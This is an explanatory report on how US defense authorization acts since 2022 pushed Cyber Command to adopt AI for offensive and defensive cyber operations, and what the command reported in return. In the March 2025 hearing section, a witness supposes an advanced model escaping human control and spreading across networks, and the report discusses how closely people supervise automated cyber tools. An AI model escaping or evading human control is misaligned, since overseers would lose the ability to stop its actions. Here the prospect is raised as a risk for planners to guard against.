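# AI for cyber operations in the US defense authorization acts: what Congress asked of Cyber Command and what it got

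## 2022: Congress orders a five-year plan for AI in cyber operations

United States Cyber Command directs American military cyber operations and defends the Defense Department's networks. Since 2022 Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy, to push the command to use artificial intelligence (AI). The first order came in section 1554 of the act for fiscal 2023, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2022. It gave Cyber Command and the Department's chief information officer 270 days to write a five-year roadmap and implementation plan for AI in cyber missions.

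The 2022 order covered AI for both defense and offense. In defense, a program may search millions of log entries for the few that point to an intruder, or look for flaws in the military's own code before someone else finds them. Offensive work, known as cyber effects operations, disrupts, degrades or manipulates an adversary's systems. AI might help map a foreign network, find a way in or write the tools.

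### Cyber Command and its forces

The Department set up Cyber Command in 2010. Congress wrote the command into law in December 2016, and in August 2017 President Trump ordered it elevated to a unified combatant command, the highest tier of military command. At first, the statute tasked it with preparing cyber forces for their missions. Since January 2021, its principal mission under the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* has been to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate" military planning and operations in cyberspace. When Congress wrote section 1554, the command's four-star commander also ran the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. This arrangement is known as the dual hat.

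The military services train and equip most of Cyber Command's people and supply them to the command. The teams that carry out its operations form the Cyber Mission Force, and the Cyber National Mission Force is the part of the command that counters foreign threats to the nation. Congress ordered the AI plan for a larger group, the Cyberspace Operations Forces, which a 2019 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense defines. In the same 2022 act, Congress told the Department to review that memorandum and look at defensive units outside the definition, so the group the plan was meant to serve was not quite settled.

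These forces were also short of people. Another section of the act required a plan to correct readiness shortfalls in the Cyber Mission Force, with attention to a few understaffed jobs such as access development (getting into a target system) and tool development. The AI provision also covers skill gaps.

The military services had long held the money for Cyber Mission Force teams in their own budgets. In the fiscal 2022 act, Congress gave Cyber Command's commander direct control over planning and spending the funds to train, equip, operate and sustain the force, an authority usually called budget control. According to the U.S. Code, control over spending began on January 1, 2022, and control over planning and budgeting began with fiscal 2024. The services kept military pay and the support of facilities. Without budget control, an AI plan from Cyber Command would have depended largely on money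 the services controlled.

### How a provision becomes law, and what it can do

The NDAA is policy legislation that also authorizes appropriations, according to McGarry's *FY2023 National Defense Authorization Act* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report. Fiscal 2023 was the 62nd consecutive year for which Congress passed one. An authorization approves a program and a sum for it, but the money comes from separate appropriations acts, which may provide more, less or nothing. The National Guard's association, NGAUS, opens its *FY23 NDAA Summary* (2022) by warning members that the provisions "are authorizations only and do not indicate funding."

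A provision usually starts in one of the subcommittees of the House or Senate Armed Services Committee. The full committee votes on the combined text and sends its chamber a bill and a written report explaining it. Members of both committees then negotiate one version, which both chambers must pass and the president must sign.

The fiscal 2023 act followed this route only in part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA* (2022). The Senate subcommittees drafted their parts on June 13 and 14, 2022, and the full committee approved its bill on June 16 by 23 votes to 3. The House passed its own bill in July. The Senate never took up its committee's bill. In October it turned to the House bill instead, and Senator Jack Reed, the committee's chair, offered a complete substitute based on the committee's text. Leaders of the House and Senate committees worked out an agreement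 without a formal conference, attached it to an unrelated bill and released it on December 6. The House approved it on December 8 by 350 to 80, and the Senate on December 15 by 83 to 11.

This process produces three kinds of text, which differ in legal force. The act binds the Department. A committee report records what one committee wants, and it "encourages" an agency to do something or "directs" an official to brief the committee by a certain date. Agencies generally comply, since the same committee will write next year's bill, but the report is not law. The joint explanatory statement describes what negotiators kept, changed or dropped. For fiscal 2023, it appears in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022), and the act gives it the same weight as a statement from a formal conference.

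That statement includes a small example of the difference. The House bill required the Navy to report on its plans for buying two aircraft carriers. The Senate committee wanted a similar report but had asked for it only in its committee report, which made it a strong request rather than a legal duty. The negotiators put the House provision into the law, moved the deadline from February 1 to March 1, 2023, and added that one combined document would satisfy both.

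### The Cybersecurity Subcommittee and the origin of the order

The Senate Armed Services Committee's nine-member Cybersecurity Subcommittee, created in 2017, oversees cyber forces and policy. According to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense*, Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, chaired it from 2017 to early 2021, was ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) for the next four years, and has chaired it again since 2025. He was in the minority when the committee drafted the AI provision.

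Section 1554 comes almost word for word from section 1629 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023*, with the same deadline, the same two lead officials and the same thirteen elements. The negotiators made one substantive addition, a clause tying the plan to another section of the act, which covers Cyber Command's technical systems.

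The Senate Armed Services Committee explained its reasons in its accompanying report. It noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense, had stressed the importance of AI in cyber operations. The committee was concerned about a "lack of adoption" both at Cyber Command and among those who secure the Department's networks. It was particularly bothered that the Deputy Secretary of Defense's initiative to bring better AI to the combatant commands included nothing for Cyber Command. The omission is odd, since cyber operations already depend on software and data.

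Rounds was the senior Republican on the subcommittee responsible for the subject and presumably had a hand in section 1554, but the evidence does not show that it was his provision. The subcommittee drafted its part of the bill in a closed session, so outsiders could not see who offered what. Reed reported the bill for the committee, whose explanation of the provision names no senator. On a page about cybersecurity from Rounds's years as ranking member, his office described his support for stronger defensive and offensive capabilities and for the use of AI in defense, but did not claim that he wrote the provision.

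Alexandra Seymour of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told the news site DefenseScoop in December 2022 that earlier defense acts had focused more on ethics, workforce and organization, while this one focused on putting the technology to use. Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recalled that a previous head of Cyber Command had called AI "foundational to the future of cybersecurity" in 2016. Allen paraphrased Congress's message six years later as "Tell me how you're going to make it happen."

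### What section 1554 requires

The full text is short enough to read in a few minutes in AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies. Two officials must write the plan jointly: the commander of Cyber Command and the Department's chief information officer, who is responsible for its networks and their security. They must coordinate with four others:

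- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the Department's AI work
- the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research
- the director of the NSA
- the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering

Because the commander of Cyber Command also directs the National Security Agency, the law in effect required him to coordinate with himself. Congress did not list the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force among the officials to be consulted, even though the plan had to assign them roles and their departments supply the forces and were still running many of the programs.

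The plan was due on September 19, 2023, 270 days after December 23, 2022. Within 30 days of completing it, the two leads had to give a classified briefing to the congressional defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers). If they completed the plan on its due date, the briefing was due by October 19, but a late plan would push that date back.

Congress listed thirteen elements that the plan must contain. Grouped by subject, they are these:

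| Subject | Paragraphs of the list | What the plan must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 1, 2 | AI systems, applications and data for cyber missions, in order of priority, and a plan to develop, acquire, adopt and sustain them |
| Responsibility | 3 | The roles of seven offices or groups of officials, from Cyber Command to the military departments |
| Starting point | 4, 5, 7 | AI already in use or in prototype; gaps in capability and skill to close first; longer-term gaps for defense researchers |
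| Users | 6 | Ways for operators to give feedback during research, wargames and experiments, with a formal record of lessons |
| Progress | 8, 11 | A maturity model, and interim and final metrics of adoption for each activity |
| Threat | 9 | A five-year assessment of adversaries' AI, with planned responses |
| Time and money | 10, 12 | A schedule with milestones, investments and spending, and any extra funds, authorities or policies needed |
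| Other | 13 | Whatever else the two leads consider appropriate |

The first paragraph defines the field more than any other by naming four areas the plan must cover. The first two are using AI to improve the security of the Department's systems and using it in cyber effects operations. The third is finding and reducing weaknesses in the military's own AI systems, since an opponent who can feed false data to a detection program may be able to evade it. The fourth is preparing defenses against adversaries' AI-enabled attacks. The statute describes offensive use in eight words, "uses of artificial intelligence for cyber effects operations." Congress attached no conditions there about targets, testing or human approval, which leaves those questions to whatever rules already govern such operations.

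Cyber Command and the chief information officer must produce the threat assessment with the Defense Intelligence Agency. It must include a "net technical assessment," which compares what the United States and its adversaries are doing with AI in cyberspace. Congress could learn from that comparison whether the United States was adopting AI more slowly than its adversaries, which is arguably what it most needed to know. The comparison is also the part of the assessment least likely to become public.

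A maturity model describes the stages of doing a job, from crude to advanced. Congress wanted the stages to describe cyber capabilities "agnostic of the enabling technology solutions," that is, by their results rather than by the products that achieve them. It also wanted the model to show where commercial or government developers could help fill a gap.

As an invented example, suppose the capability is finding an intruder on a military network. At the first stage, analysts search records by hand and take a week. At the second, software ranks the suspicious events and the analysts need a day. At the third, software gathers the evidence and proposes which machines to cut off, and a person decides within the hour. An older rule-based program that did the same job within the hour would also reach the third stage. The adoption metrics instead measure how widely the AI tool is used. An interim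 metric might be that a third of the defensive teams use it in their daily work after two years, and a final one that nine in ten do so after five.

Adoption can rise without any improvement in performance. In the example, every team might open the tool each morning while the hunt for an intruder still takes a week. Congress required interim and final metrics only for adoption. The maturity model could have supplied a test of performance, but only if its stages were measurable, and the statute requires only "phases" or "identified milestones." A plan could meet every requirement on the list and still leave Congress unable to tell whether the forces had become better at their work.

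### The tie to Cyber Command's technical systems

The negotiators' clause requires the roadmap to be consistent with section 1509 of the same act, which concerns the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the systems that support all kinds of military cyber operations. The services had been managing the architecture's component programs. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to establish a program executive office, in effect a central management and buying office, inside Cyber Command, and to move the programs there once the office was ready, or within five years at the latest. The Senate committee's original version had left open whether the office would be inside the command.

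Section 1509, which the U.S. Code reproduces in full, gives the new office central technical authority over the architecture. The office must also support connecting data, analytics, and offensive and defensive tools from other programs. This matters for AI because a detection model needs a steady supply of network data and a place to run, and an operator needs to see its output alongside everything else. A separate AI plan could have produced tools that did not fit the systems the teams use.

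Section 1509 also ordered DARPA and the program office to run a program called Constellation, which would mature promising cyber technologies, bring them into the architecture and then pass them to Cyber Command for use. That description is not specific to AI, but Congress also required consultation with DARPA on the roadmap, which suggests that it expected some AI work to reach Cyber Command this way. Control of the architecture was being transferred over roughly the same five years that the roadmap was to cover, so a delay in one could easily hold up the other.

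### What Congress left out

Section 1554 requires the plan to include its cost and any further funds needed, but provides no money for it. A separate part of the act authorized money for AI at Cyber Command. The Senate Armed Services Committee had recommended adding $50 million for AI systems and applications at the command to a $234.6 million request for the Air Force research line that supports cyber operations technology. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported an increase of the same size in the final bill. Because this was an authorization, the appropriations committees still had to provide the money, and none of it was reserved for the plan.

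The budget calendar delayed funding further. September 19, 2023 was twelve days before fiscal 2024 began, and the president's budget request for that year had been due that February. The first regular request that could reflect a finished roadmap was the one for fiscal 2025.

The AI provision also lacked requirements that the Senate Armed Services Committee put in neighboring sections of the same bill. Section 1630 required the chief information officer to complete a pilot program on data analytics by February 1, 2024, but the AI provision just before it required no pilot. Section 1625 required the Navy to submit an unclassified report on civilian cyber careers, which the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, would then review. The AI roadmap was to have a classified briefing, with no public version and no audit. Some secrecy is reasonable for a document about offensive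 operations and intelligence on adversaries, but it is harder to justify for a schedule of milestones or a count of teams using a tool. The law could have asked for an unclassified summary of those.

The AI roadmap also carried no penalty for lateness. Two sections later in the bill, the committee proposed withholding a quarter of certain operating funds of the Office of the Secretary of Defense until the Department delivered an overdue plan for protecting its contractors from cyberattack. That plan had been due under an act passed in 2019, and the committee had evidently lost patience. The AI roadmap was a first request, so a milder approach made sense. But if the Department missed the September deadline, or finished the plan and then neglected it, the committees could apply pressure only in the usual ways, through questions at hearings and the next year's bill. A yearly check on the roadmap's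 milestones came only later.

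## 2023 to early 2025: what Cyber Command reported and set up

Cyber Command appears to have finished the AI roadmap on time and briefed Congress on it late. On September 5, 2023, two weeks before the September 19 deadline, General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, told a Washington conference that the five-year plan was complete, MeriTalk reported. He gave almost no detail. Matishak, in *NSA, Cyber Command recently wrapped studies on AI use, director says*, quoted him as saying little beyond "We have a five-year plan." His successor, General Timothy Haugh, told senators in *Posture Statement of General Timothy D. Haugh* (2024) that the roadmap was "finalized in September 2023," but did not give the day. Even if the last edits came after the deadline, the roadmap was at most eleven days late.

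The classified briefing was therefore due no later than the end of October 2023. Rounds later put it in "early 2024" at an April 2025 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). If he had the date right, the briefing was at least two months late. No public source gives the exact day of either event. The delay left the committees little time, if any, to study the plan before the president's fiscal 2025 budget was due in February 2024.

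### What the command said about the plan

In April 2024 Haugh described three areas of work: delivering AI for every kind of cyber mission, countering AI threats while exploiting new opportunities, and making it easier for the forces to adopt AI. More than a dozen partner organizations were helping. That September, a year after the command finished the roadmap, Michael Clark, its deputy director of plans and policy, gave a fuller account at a conference hosted by the software company C3 AI.

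Clark's plan had over 100 activities, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024). They covered areas such as security, national defense and contested logistics (moving supplies while an enemy tries to stop them). The command would begin with more than 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives.

Congress had not ordered any pilots, so the command itself chose to run the 60. The choice was reasonable, since a short trial can show at little expense whether a commercial model works on military data. But the figures measure only activity. In its announcement, the command did not explain what counts as a pilot, whether the 60 pilots are among the 100 activities, or how many were under way before the roadmap. Some probably were, since Haugh had said that the cyber forces had used AI for years.

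Clark said the obstacles were hiring people with the right skills, building infrastructure, and policy constraints. In April 2025 Lieutenant General William Hartman, by then acting commander, told senators that the command had filled only a little over half of its civilian posts. He explained that the command had received all of its authority to fill them within about the previous eighteen months, and that a hiring freeze was now delaying new recruits.

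Clark's plan included work with the NSA on computing and AI, and Haugh had spoken of sharing computing resources between the agency and Cyber Command. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA concerns a roadmap for high-performance computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Large AI models need that kind of computing, but the provision relates only indirectly to cyber operations. Clark did not specify in the announcement which policies stood in the way.

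### The AI task force

The command gave the job of carrying out the roadmap to an AI task force. Haugh said he wanted to move from "opportunistic" uses of AI to "systematic adoption," according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*. The task force has three jobs:

- delivering AI capabilities for the Cyber Mission Force's operations
- preparing the command to adopt AI, including the policies and standards for using it responsibly and securely
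- countering AI threats

As part of the last job, the task force studies how to secure large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and how foreign states might target them. The command formally established the task force in April 2024 after several months of preparation, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM's new AI task force working under elite defensive operations unit* (2024).

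The AI task force began as a headquarters effort. Hartman said the command had a good plan "from a staff standpoint" but could add more by putting the tools into operation, so it moved most of the task force's staff to the Cyber National Mission Force and hired more AI specialists. The mission force has 39 joint teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom's AI task force housed within its elite cyber unit*, and its commander could call on the task force when she had a hard problem. The move put developers beside some of the military's best operators, but it may also have made the results harder to generalize, since a tool that works for an elite team could be too demanding for an ordinary one.

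Hartman said the task force pilots a tool for 90 days and evaluates it. If the tool works, the command can extend it across the force. If it fails or meets no real need, the task force turns to something else. Plans for fiscal 2026 added evaluation in the Cyber National Mission Force's own laboratory, according to SC Media's *US Cyber Command launches AI cyber ops project*. Neither account gives the passing score or the number of tools that have passed.

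Cyber Command could also get AI capabilities through Constellation, its program with DARPA. In May 2024 the command announced a binding agreement with DARPA on the program's governance, responsibilities and budgeting goals. A year later Hartman said that Constellation was passing capabilities to the force and that most of them were based on AI, but he named no examples.

Some figures and projects that look like Cyber Command's belong to the NSA. Haugh ran both organizations and often discussed them together. GovCIO Media & Research's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* reports more than 170 generative AI projects and a trial with over 7,000 analysts. The trial was the NSA's, and the projects appear to have been too. Breaking Defense clarified in a correction that an AI service for penetration testing, in which software probes a network as an attacker would, was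 also an NSA project.

### Panoptic Junction and other network monitoring

The best-documented pilot, Army Cyber Command's network-monitoring tool Panoptic Junction, had little to do with section 1554. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then its commander, asked in early 2023 for ways to automate difficult tasks, and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton built the prototype with off-the-shelf AI. Cyber Command then chose the tool to satisfy President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required a pilot for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order*.

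The tool looks for "living off the land," a technique in which an intruder uses legitimate accounts and software already on the network. Antivirus programs often miss it because there may be no malicious file to find. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation disclosed in May 2023, used this technique to get into American critical infrastructure. The developers then changed their tests so that one of the two main scenarios imitated Volt Typhoon's behavior.

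Panoptic Junction works in two stages. It first combines threat intelligence with records from the system the Department uses to authorize its computer systems, to identify the risks that matter most for a particular part of the network. A second set of AI functions then uses those risks to guide its search of the event logs. Suppose the records show that administrators manage a group of servers remotely, and intelligence shows that an adversary is abusing the same remote-access software. The second stage would prioritize unusual remote logins to those servers, which a general-purpose detector might leave among thousands of minor alerts.

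According to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, Barrett said the prototype had detected malicious traffic effectively, and that anything it missed was either an unsuccessful attack or arguably benign. This is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because she gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Defenders would also usually want to know about an unsuccessful attack, since the attacker may try again. One aim of the 12-month pilot that followed was to reduce false positives, so these were evidently a nuisance. In August 2025, nine months after the announcement, FedTech (2025) still described the Army as expanding the tool into a 12-month production pilot, so either the first pilot had started late or a second had followed it.

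On April 2, 2025, Morgan Adamski, Cyber Command's executive director, gave the closest thing to a measured result. According to CyberScoop's *Cyber Command touts AI-driven gains in cybersecurity, network monitoring*, she said generative AI had cut the time needed to analyze malicious traffic from days and weeks to hours and minutes. She also described a tool that monitors key points on the Defense Department's network, which serves over three million users. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations* reports that the tool had found malicious activity nobody had seen before.

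Unlike Clark's figures, which measured activity, Adamski's claim is at least about performance. If it holds across ordinary work, the gain is large. But a change from "days and weeks" to "hours and minutes" could describe one impressive case or a typical one. The claim also leaves out accuracy, and an analyst who gets a wrong answer in ten minutes may spend the next week working from it.

### The hearing of April 9, 2025

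A week later Hartman appeared before the Cybersecurity Subcommittee on short notice because the administration had just fired Haugh. Rounds asked what the command had done to speed up the roadmap's "capabilities and milestones" since the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, earlier that year.

Hartman said that over the previous twelve months the command had run AI pilots to secure the Department's network at its edge, on network devices and on the computers people use. He called them "very successful." He said the command had also put large language models into its offensive capabilities and its "hunt forward" kits, the equipment its teams take abroad to search partner countries' networks for intruders. He did not explain what the models do or how much they may do without a person's approval. Rounds had asked about a milestone the command had reached early, but Hartman did not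 name one.

His prepared testimony was similarly brief. Hartman (2025), in *Posture Statement of Lieutenant General William J. Hartman*, described a growing series of pilots "having operational impact today." He also told the subcommittee that the command had a plan to bring the six programs of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture under its own program office. Congress had allowed five years for the transfer, and after more than two years the services were still managing those programs.

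Senator Tom Cotton asked whether AI tools could help close the cybersecurity skills gap. In written answers after the hearing, Hartman replied that AI copilots and "agentic assistants," programs that carry out tasks in several steps, were "not yet fielded" and that the command planned to begin deploying them in fiscal 2026. This does not necessarily contradict his testimony, because putting a language model in a specialist's kit is a much smaller undertaking than providing an assistant for the whole workforce. Still, nineteen months after finishing a plan for rapid adoption, the command had not yet fielded the tools meant to help less experienced personnel.

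Cotton asked seven questions about AI and related tools. Hartman referred four entirely to a classified annex, including one on whether the command had changed its strategy or investments after DeepSeek. He answered two in part. The only one he answered fully in public was about software for complying with cybersecurity rules, which he said was not a focus of the command's AI investment.

### The thirteen elements against the public record

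Cyber Command has not published the roadmap, so outsiders can compare the law's list only with what officials have said about it. The table covers statements up to April 2025.

| Required element | What officials have said publicly |
|---|---|
| 1. Priority uses of AI | Defense, offense and AI threats are all included; no ranking |
| 2. Plan to acquire and sustain AI | Totals for activities, pilots and initiatives; no plan for individual systems |
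| 3. Roles of seven offices | The task force leads implementation; little on the other offices |
| 4. AI already in use | A few examples; no inventory |
| 5. Gaps to close first | Talent, infrastructure and policy, in general terms |
| 6. Operator feedback | Pilots take place inside an operational force; no formal record of lessons described |
| 7. Long-term research gaps | None identified |
| 8. Maturity model | Not described |
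| 9. Threat assessment | General warnings about China and Russia; no comparison with the United States |
| 10. Schedule and spending | Rounds referred to milestones; no dates or costs |
| 11. Adoption metrics | None given |
| 12. Extra money, powers or policies | A general need for long-term funding; no list |
| 13. Other topics | Not described |

Outsiders cannot confirm that the roadmap fully meets any of the substantive requirements. They know least about the maturity model and the adoption metrics, which would help most in judging progress. This does not show that the command left anything out. Rounds had evidently learned of milestones, and a later law also refers to them.

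### Secrecy and its cost

There are good reasons to classify much of the plan. An intruder who knew where the monitoring tools were could avoid them, and a list of skill gaps would show an adversary which weaknesses to exploit. Haugh told senators in April 2024 that he could not publicly disclose how the command had deterred Chinese and Russian operations, and offered examples in closed session, according to The Washington Times (2024). Congress does get some of this information. Before an open hearing on AI in March 2025, the subcommittee met privately with experts from Cyber Command, DARPA and the Department's AI office, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

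At the April hearing, Senator Angus King argued to Hartman that deterrence fails if the adversary doesn't know what the United States can do. He was talking about cyber retaliation in general. His point applies only partly to AI, since a government can advertise that it has a capability without explaining how it works.

The pilots show most clearly how withholding information limits outside scrutiny. Cyber Command published how many it planned, so it is hard to see why it could not also publish how many it had finished and how many of those had led to a tool in regular use. Neither figure would reveal a sensor's location to an adversary. Without them, researchers and the public have to rely on officials' descriptions of their own successes and on whatever the committees learn in private.

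## 2025: the Senate subcommittee seeks a second roadmap, and what became law

Two weeks before Hartman testified, the Cybersecurity Subcommittee asked three people outside government how the Department could speed up its use of AI in cyber operations. Rounds and the new ranking member, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, were the only senators who attended the hearing on March 25, 2025, which lasted just under an hour. Jim Mitre came from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. Dan Tadross came from Scale AI, which prepares data for training and testing models, and David Ferris came from Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. Both companies sell AI to governments, so they stood to gain if the Department bought faster, as Tadross and Ferris urged.

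### Speed, guardrails and the three witnesses

Rounds argued that competition with China required the Department to bring commercial AI into its cyber tools securely but fast. He said the release of DeepSeek had made it clear that without quick action "China will not be playing catch up. We will." He called American technology companies one of the country's advantages in cyberspace and warned that the gap was closing.

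Rosen, a former computer programmer, wanted innovation too, but with guardrails (limits on what AI systems may do) and benchmarks (tests of their abilities). She asked all three witnesses for a common policy language that would let Congress oversee AI without writing rules that soon go out of date, but none of them really offered one. Mitre left regulation to the government. Tadross doubted that anyone could write the full answer in advance and preferred to experiment where the risks were low. Ferris leaned toward "agility" but said that buyers must be able to see where a model's data came from and how its developer had built in safety measures.

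The answers on benchmarks were more useful. Tadross said that language models often score too high on public tests because the questions were in their training data. Scale was building private tests with the Pentagon's AI office and a Washington research group. Ferris also recommended custom tests, with people judging some of the results, and asked Congress to support testing for specific defense uses. Both companies stand to gain from such work, but the technical point is sound, because a model that has memorized a published hacking exercise may fail on an unfamiliar network.

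Mitre spoke mostly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or exceed people on a wide range of mental tasks. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Whoever had such a model might disable an opponent's cyber forces before they could hit back. The model might also help amateurs write malware, or escape human control and act on its own across networks. Mitre wanted the Department to plan for a loss of control and for a Chinese breakthrough, and to stay in close contact with the private developers who would probably see either coming first. He added that, historically, adopting a technology has mattered more than being first to invent it, which was probably his most relevant point for a subcommittee worried about slow adoption at Cyber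 Command.

Tadross complained that the Department was stuck in a "research and pilot mindset." He said it had not launched a new AI program in nearly a decade, while the Chinese military had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024 alone. Cyber Command's plan for more than 60 pilots fits his description, although Hartman soon testified that some of the command's AI was in operational use. Tadross also said that China had spent at least $1.2 billion in a year on data labeling, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. Scale sells this service, which marks up raw data so that a model can learn from it. He gave no source for these figures in his spoken testimony. As an example of waste, he said that after a command-post exercise the military wipes or shelves the hard drives holding the staff's messages, which could help to train and test AI for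 the same work.

Ferris concentrated on procurement. He said that a contracting officer can buy anything under $250,000 without a competition, and that a higher limit already applies to some urgent needs, including defense against cyberattack. He proposed a similar exception for AI, which would have let ordinary contracting officers buy AI tools without going through specialist offices such as DARPA. Because the higher limit already covered some cyber defense, Cyber Command might have gained less than other buyers. Ferris also argued for small models built for one job. Cohere had models that ran on two graphics processors and was working toward models that could run on laptops, which would suit teams that take their equipment abroad.

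### How closely people must supervise

Rounds asked the witnesses how closely people should supervise automated systems, in both offense and defense. A human "in the loop" makes each decision, while a human "on the loop" arms the system and watches it act. Rounds used "over the loop" to mean that nobody takes part once the system is running. He gave the example of a ship under missile attack, with less than a minute to identify the missile, choose a weapon and fire.

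Ferris said customers were using AI with people in or on the loop, and he had not yet seen it go further. Tadross thought the level of human involvement should depend on how fast the decision has to be made. Existing ship defenses can fire by themselves because they follow fixed, well-understood triggers. Before a commander could trust an AI system in the same way, he said, the Department would have to test it thoroughly and be able to retrain it when conditions changed. Mitre warned that dependence on AI creates new weaknesses, and asked whether some systems would need a kill switch. Rosen was the most uneasy. If machines are going to make the choices on both sides, she asked, why not fight the war as a video game and save lives? People on the ground would still suffer the consequences of what the machines did.

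The hearing was about cyber operations, but the discussion of supervision was mostly about missiles, drones and military staff work. In a cyber case, software might detect an intruder on a military server. With a person in the loop, it recommends cutting off the server and waits for an analyst to agree. With a person on the loop, it cuts off the server and the analyst can reconnect it. With people over the loop, it acts under rules they set beforehand, and they may learn of it only from a report. If the software is wrong, a unit might lose a few hours of work. Loose supervision is riskier with an offensive tool, which may spread to systems that nobody meant to attack and do damage that reconnecting a server would not undo. Rounds's next proposal, like the 2022 AI roadmap mandate, set no conditions on human supervision.

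### The proposal for an industry roadmap

Near the end of the hearing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Rounds asked whether there was a "safe space" where industry and the Department could regularly exchange questions and ideas. Mitre said this happened only case by case. He thought the government particularly lacked a setting where experts with security clearances could discuss sensitive matters. Tadross said the closest thing he had seen was Project Maven, a well-funded Pentagon AI program whose managers sought out technology companies. Ferris said companies depend on employees like himself who know whom to approach. A new firm without such an employee is presumably at a disadvantage, even if its product is good.

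On July 15 the committee reported S. 2296, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which included a section 1602 requiring Cyber Command to write an industry collaboration roadmap. Sixteen days later Rounds introduced the same text as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2606* (2025). A senator may do this to claim an idea publicly, or to give it a second route if the larger bill drops it. The separate bill puts Rounds's name on this proposal, but the evidence does not show his name on the 2022 mandate.

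The roadmap was to set up a framework for bringing "state-of-the-art" AI into offensive and defensive cyber operations. Cyber Command would do this by convening American AI developers, cybersecurity experts and federal offices, and by helping them exchange information. The limit to "United States" developers leaves it unclear whether Cohere, with its headquarters in Toronto, could have taken part. The plan had to address seven elements:

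- the options for managing joint research and development with industry, and the one chosen
- the AI capabilities to develop together, with uses for the near term
- how to engage companies, including contracts, security clearances and any new legal authority needed
- objectives, milestones and the status of relevant pilot programs
- ways to move a technology from development into operational use
- infrastructure and its cost
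- whether to create a new center or place the work inside an existing organization

The industry plan was narrower than the 2022 mandate. In 2022, Congress asked for a plan covering the whole adoption of AI, with an assessment of adversaries, a maturity model and metrics. The 2025 proposal dealt with only one part of that, getting technology from companies into use, and required no metrics or tests. Its list of officials reflected the change. It dropped the Department's chief information officer, who co-led the 2022 plan, and the director of the NSA. It added the Department's head of acquisition and the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military.

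The bill would have given Cyber Command until August 1, 2026 to finish the plan and until November 1 to brief the congressional defense committees. Cyber Command would then have briefed them at least once a year, from the release of the president's fiscal 2028 budget through the end of 2030. The 2022 mandate required only one briefing. The update on pilots would have been especially valuable because Cyber Command had published only the number it planned. But the bill did not require a public version, so outsiders might have learned nothing.

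There was a reasonable case for the proposal. Private companies build the most advanced models, and much of what Cyber Command would want to ask them is classified, so someone has to decide who gets a clearance and under what contract the two sides may talk. But Tadross had complained about too much planning and too little fielding, and the committee responded by asking for another plan, which Cyber Command would have finished nearly three years after completing its first roadmap.

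### What happened to the Senate's proposals

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) traces the bill's path. The committee approved it by 26 to 1 on July 9, 2025. The House passed its own bill in September, and the Senate passed an amended version of the committee's bill on October 9 by 77 to 20. Leaders of the two Armed Services Committees then negotiated a single text without a formal conference, as they had for fiscal 2023, and released it on December 8. President Trump signed the act on December 18.

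Congress appears to have dropped the industry roadmap from the final act. The Congressional Research Service summarizes 26 sections in the act's cyber title, and none of them requires one. Its summary gives no reason for the omission and mentions no briefing in its place. Negotiators would normally explain such a decision, or ask for a briefing instead, in their joint explanatory statement, which was published in the Congressional Record on December 10. But a request there would have had less legal force than section 1602. Cyber Command could still write an industry plan on its own initiative, but it would have no statutory deadline and no duty to brief Congress every year.

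Two related Senate committee proposals also have no evident counterpart in the Research Service's summary. One was for a public-private partnership on the cybersecurity of highly capable AI systems. The other was to require the Department, by December 1, 2026, to add AI, "where appropriate," to a pilot program for defending its networks. Neither roadmap order required the Department to use AI by a fixed date.

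Several other Senate proposals did reach the final act, in some cases with important changes:

| Senate proposal | Enacted section | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1604: add AI investment to the yearly budget-control review | 1542 | The review remains, and the final law ties it to the roadmap for adopting AI in cyber operations |
| 1608: put budget control for the Cyber Mission Force into the command's basic statute | 1501 | Both concern planning and budgeting for the force; the final law requires the commander to establish processes for them |
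| 1610B: bar spending on any change to the commander's authorities | 1508 | The final ban is narrower and covers reductions |
| 1627: set security requirements for buying AI | 1513 | Same subject |
| 1622: provide digital sandboxes for AI | 1534 | Same subject; a task force is to develop them and set common requirements |

Much of section 1608 of the Senate proposal would have repeated the budget control that Cyber Command already had under the fiscal 2022 act, but placed it in the permanent law on the command. The section would also have required separate budget materials for Cyber Command, which would have helped Congress trace AI spending, and talks with the services about money for reserve units.

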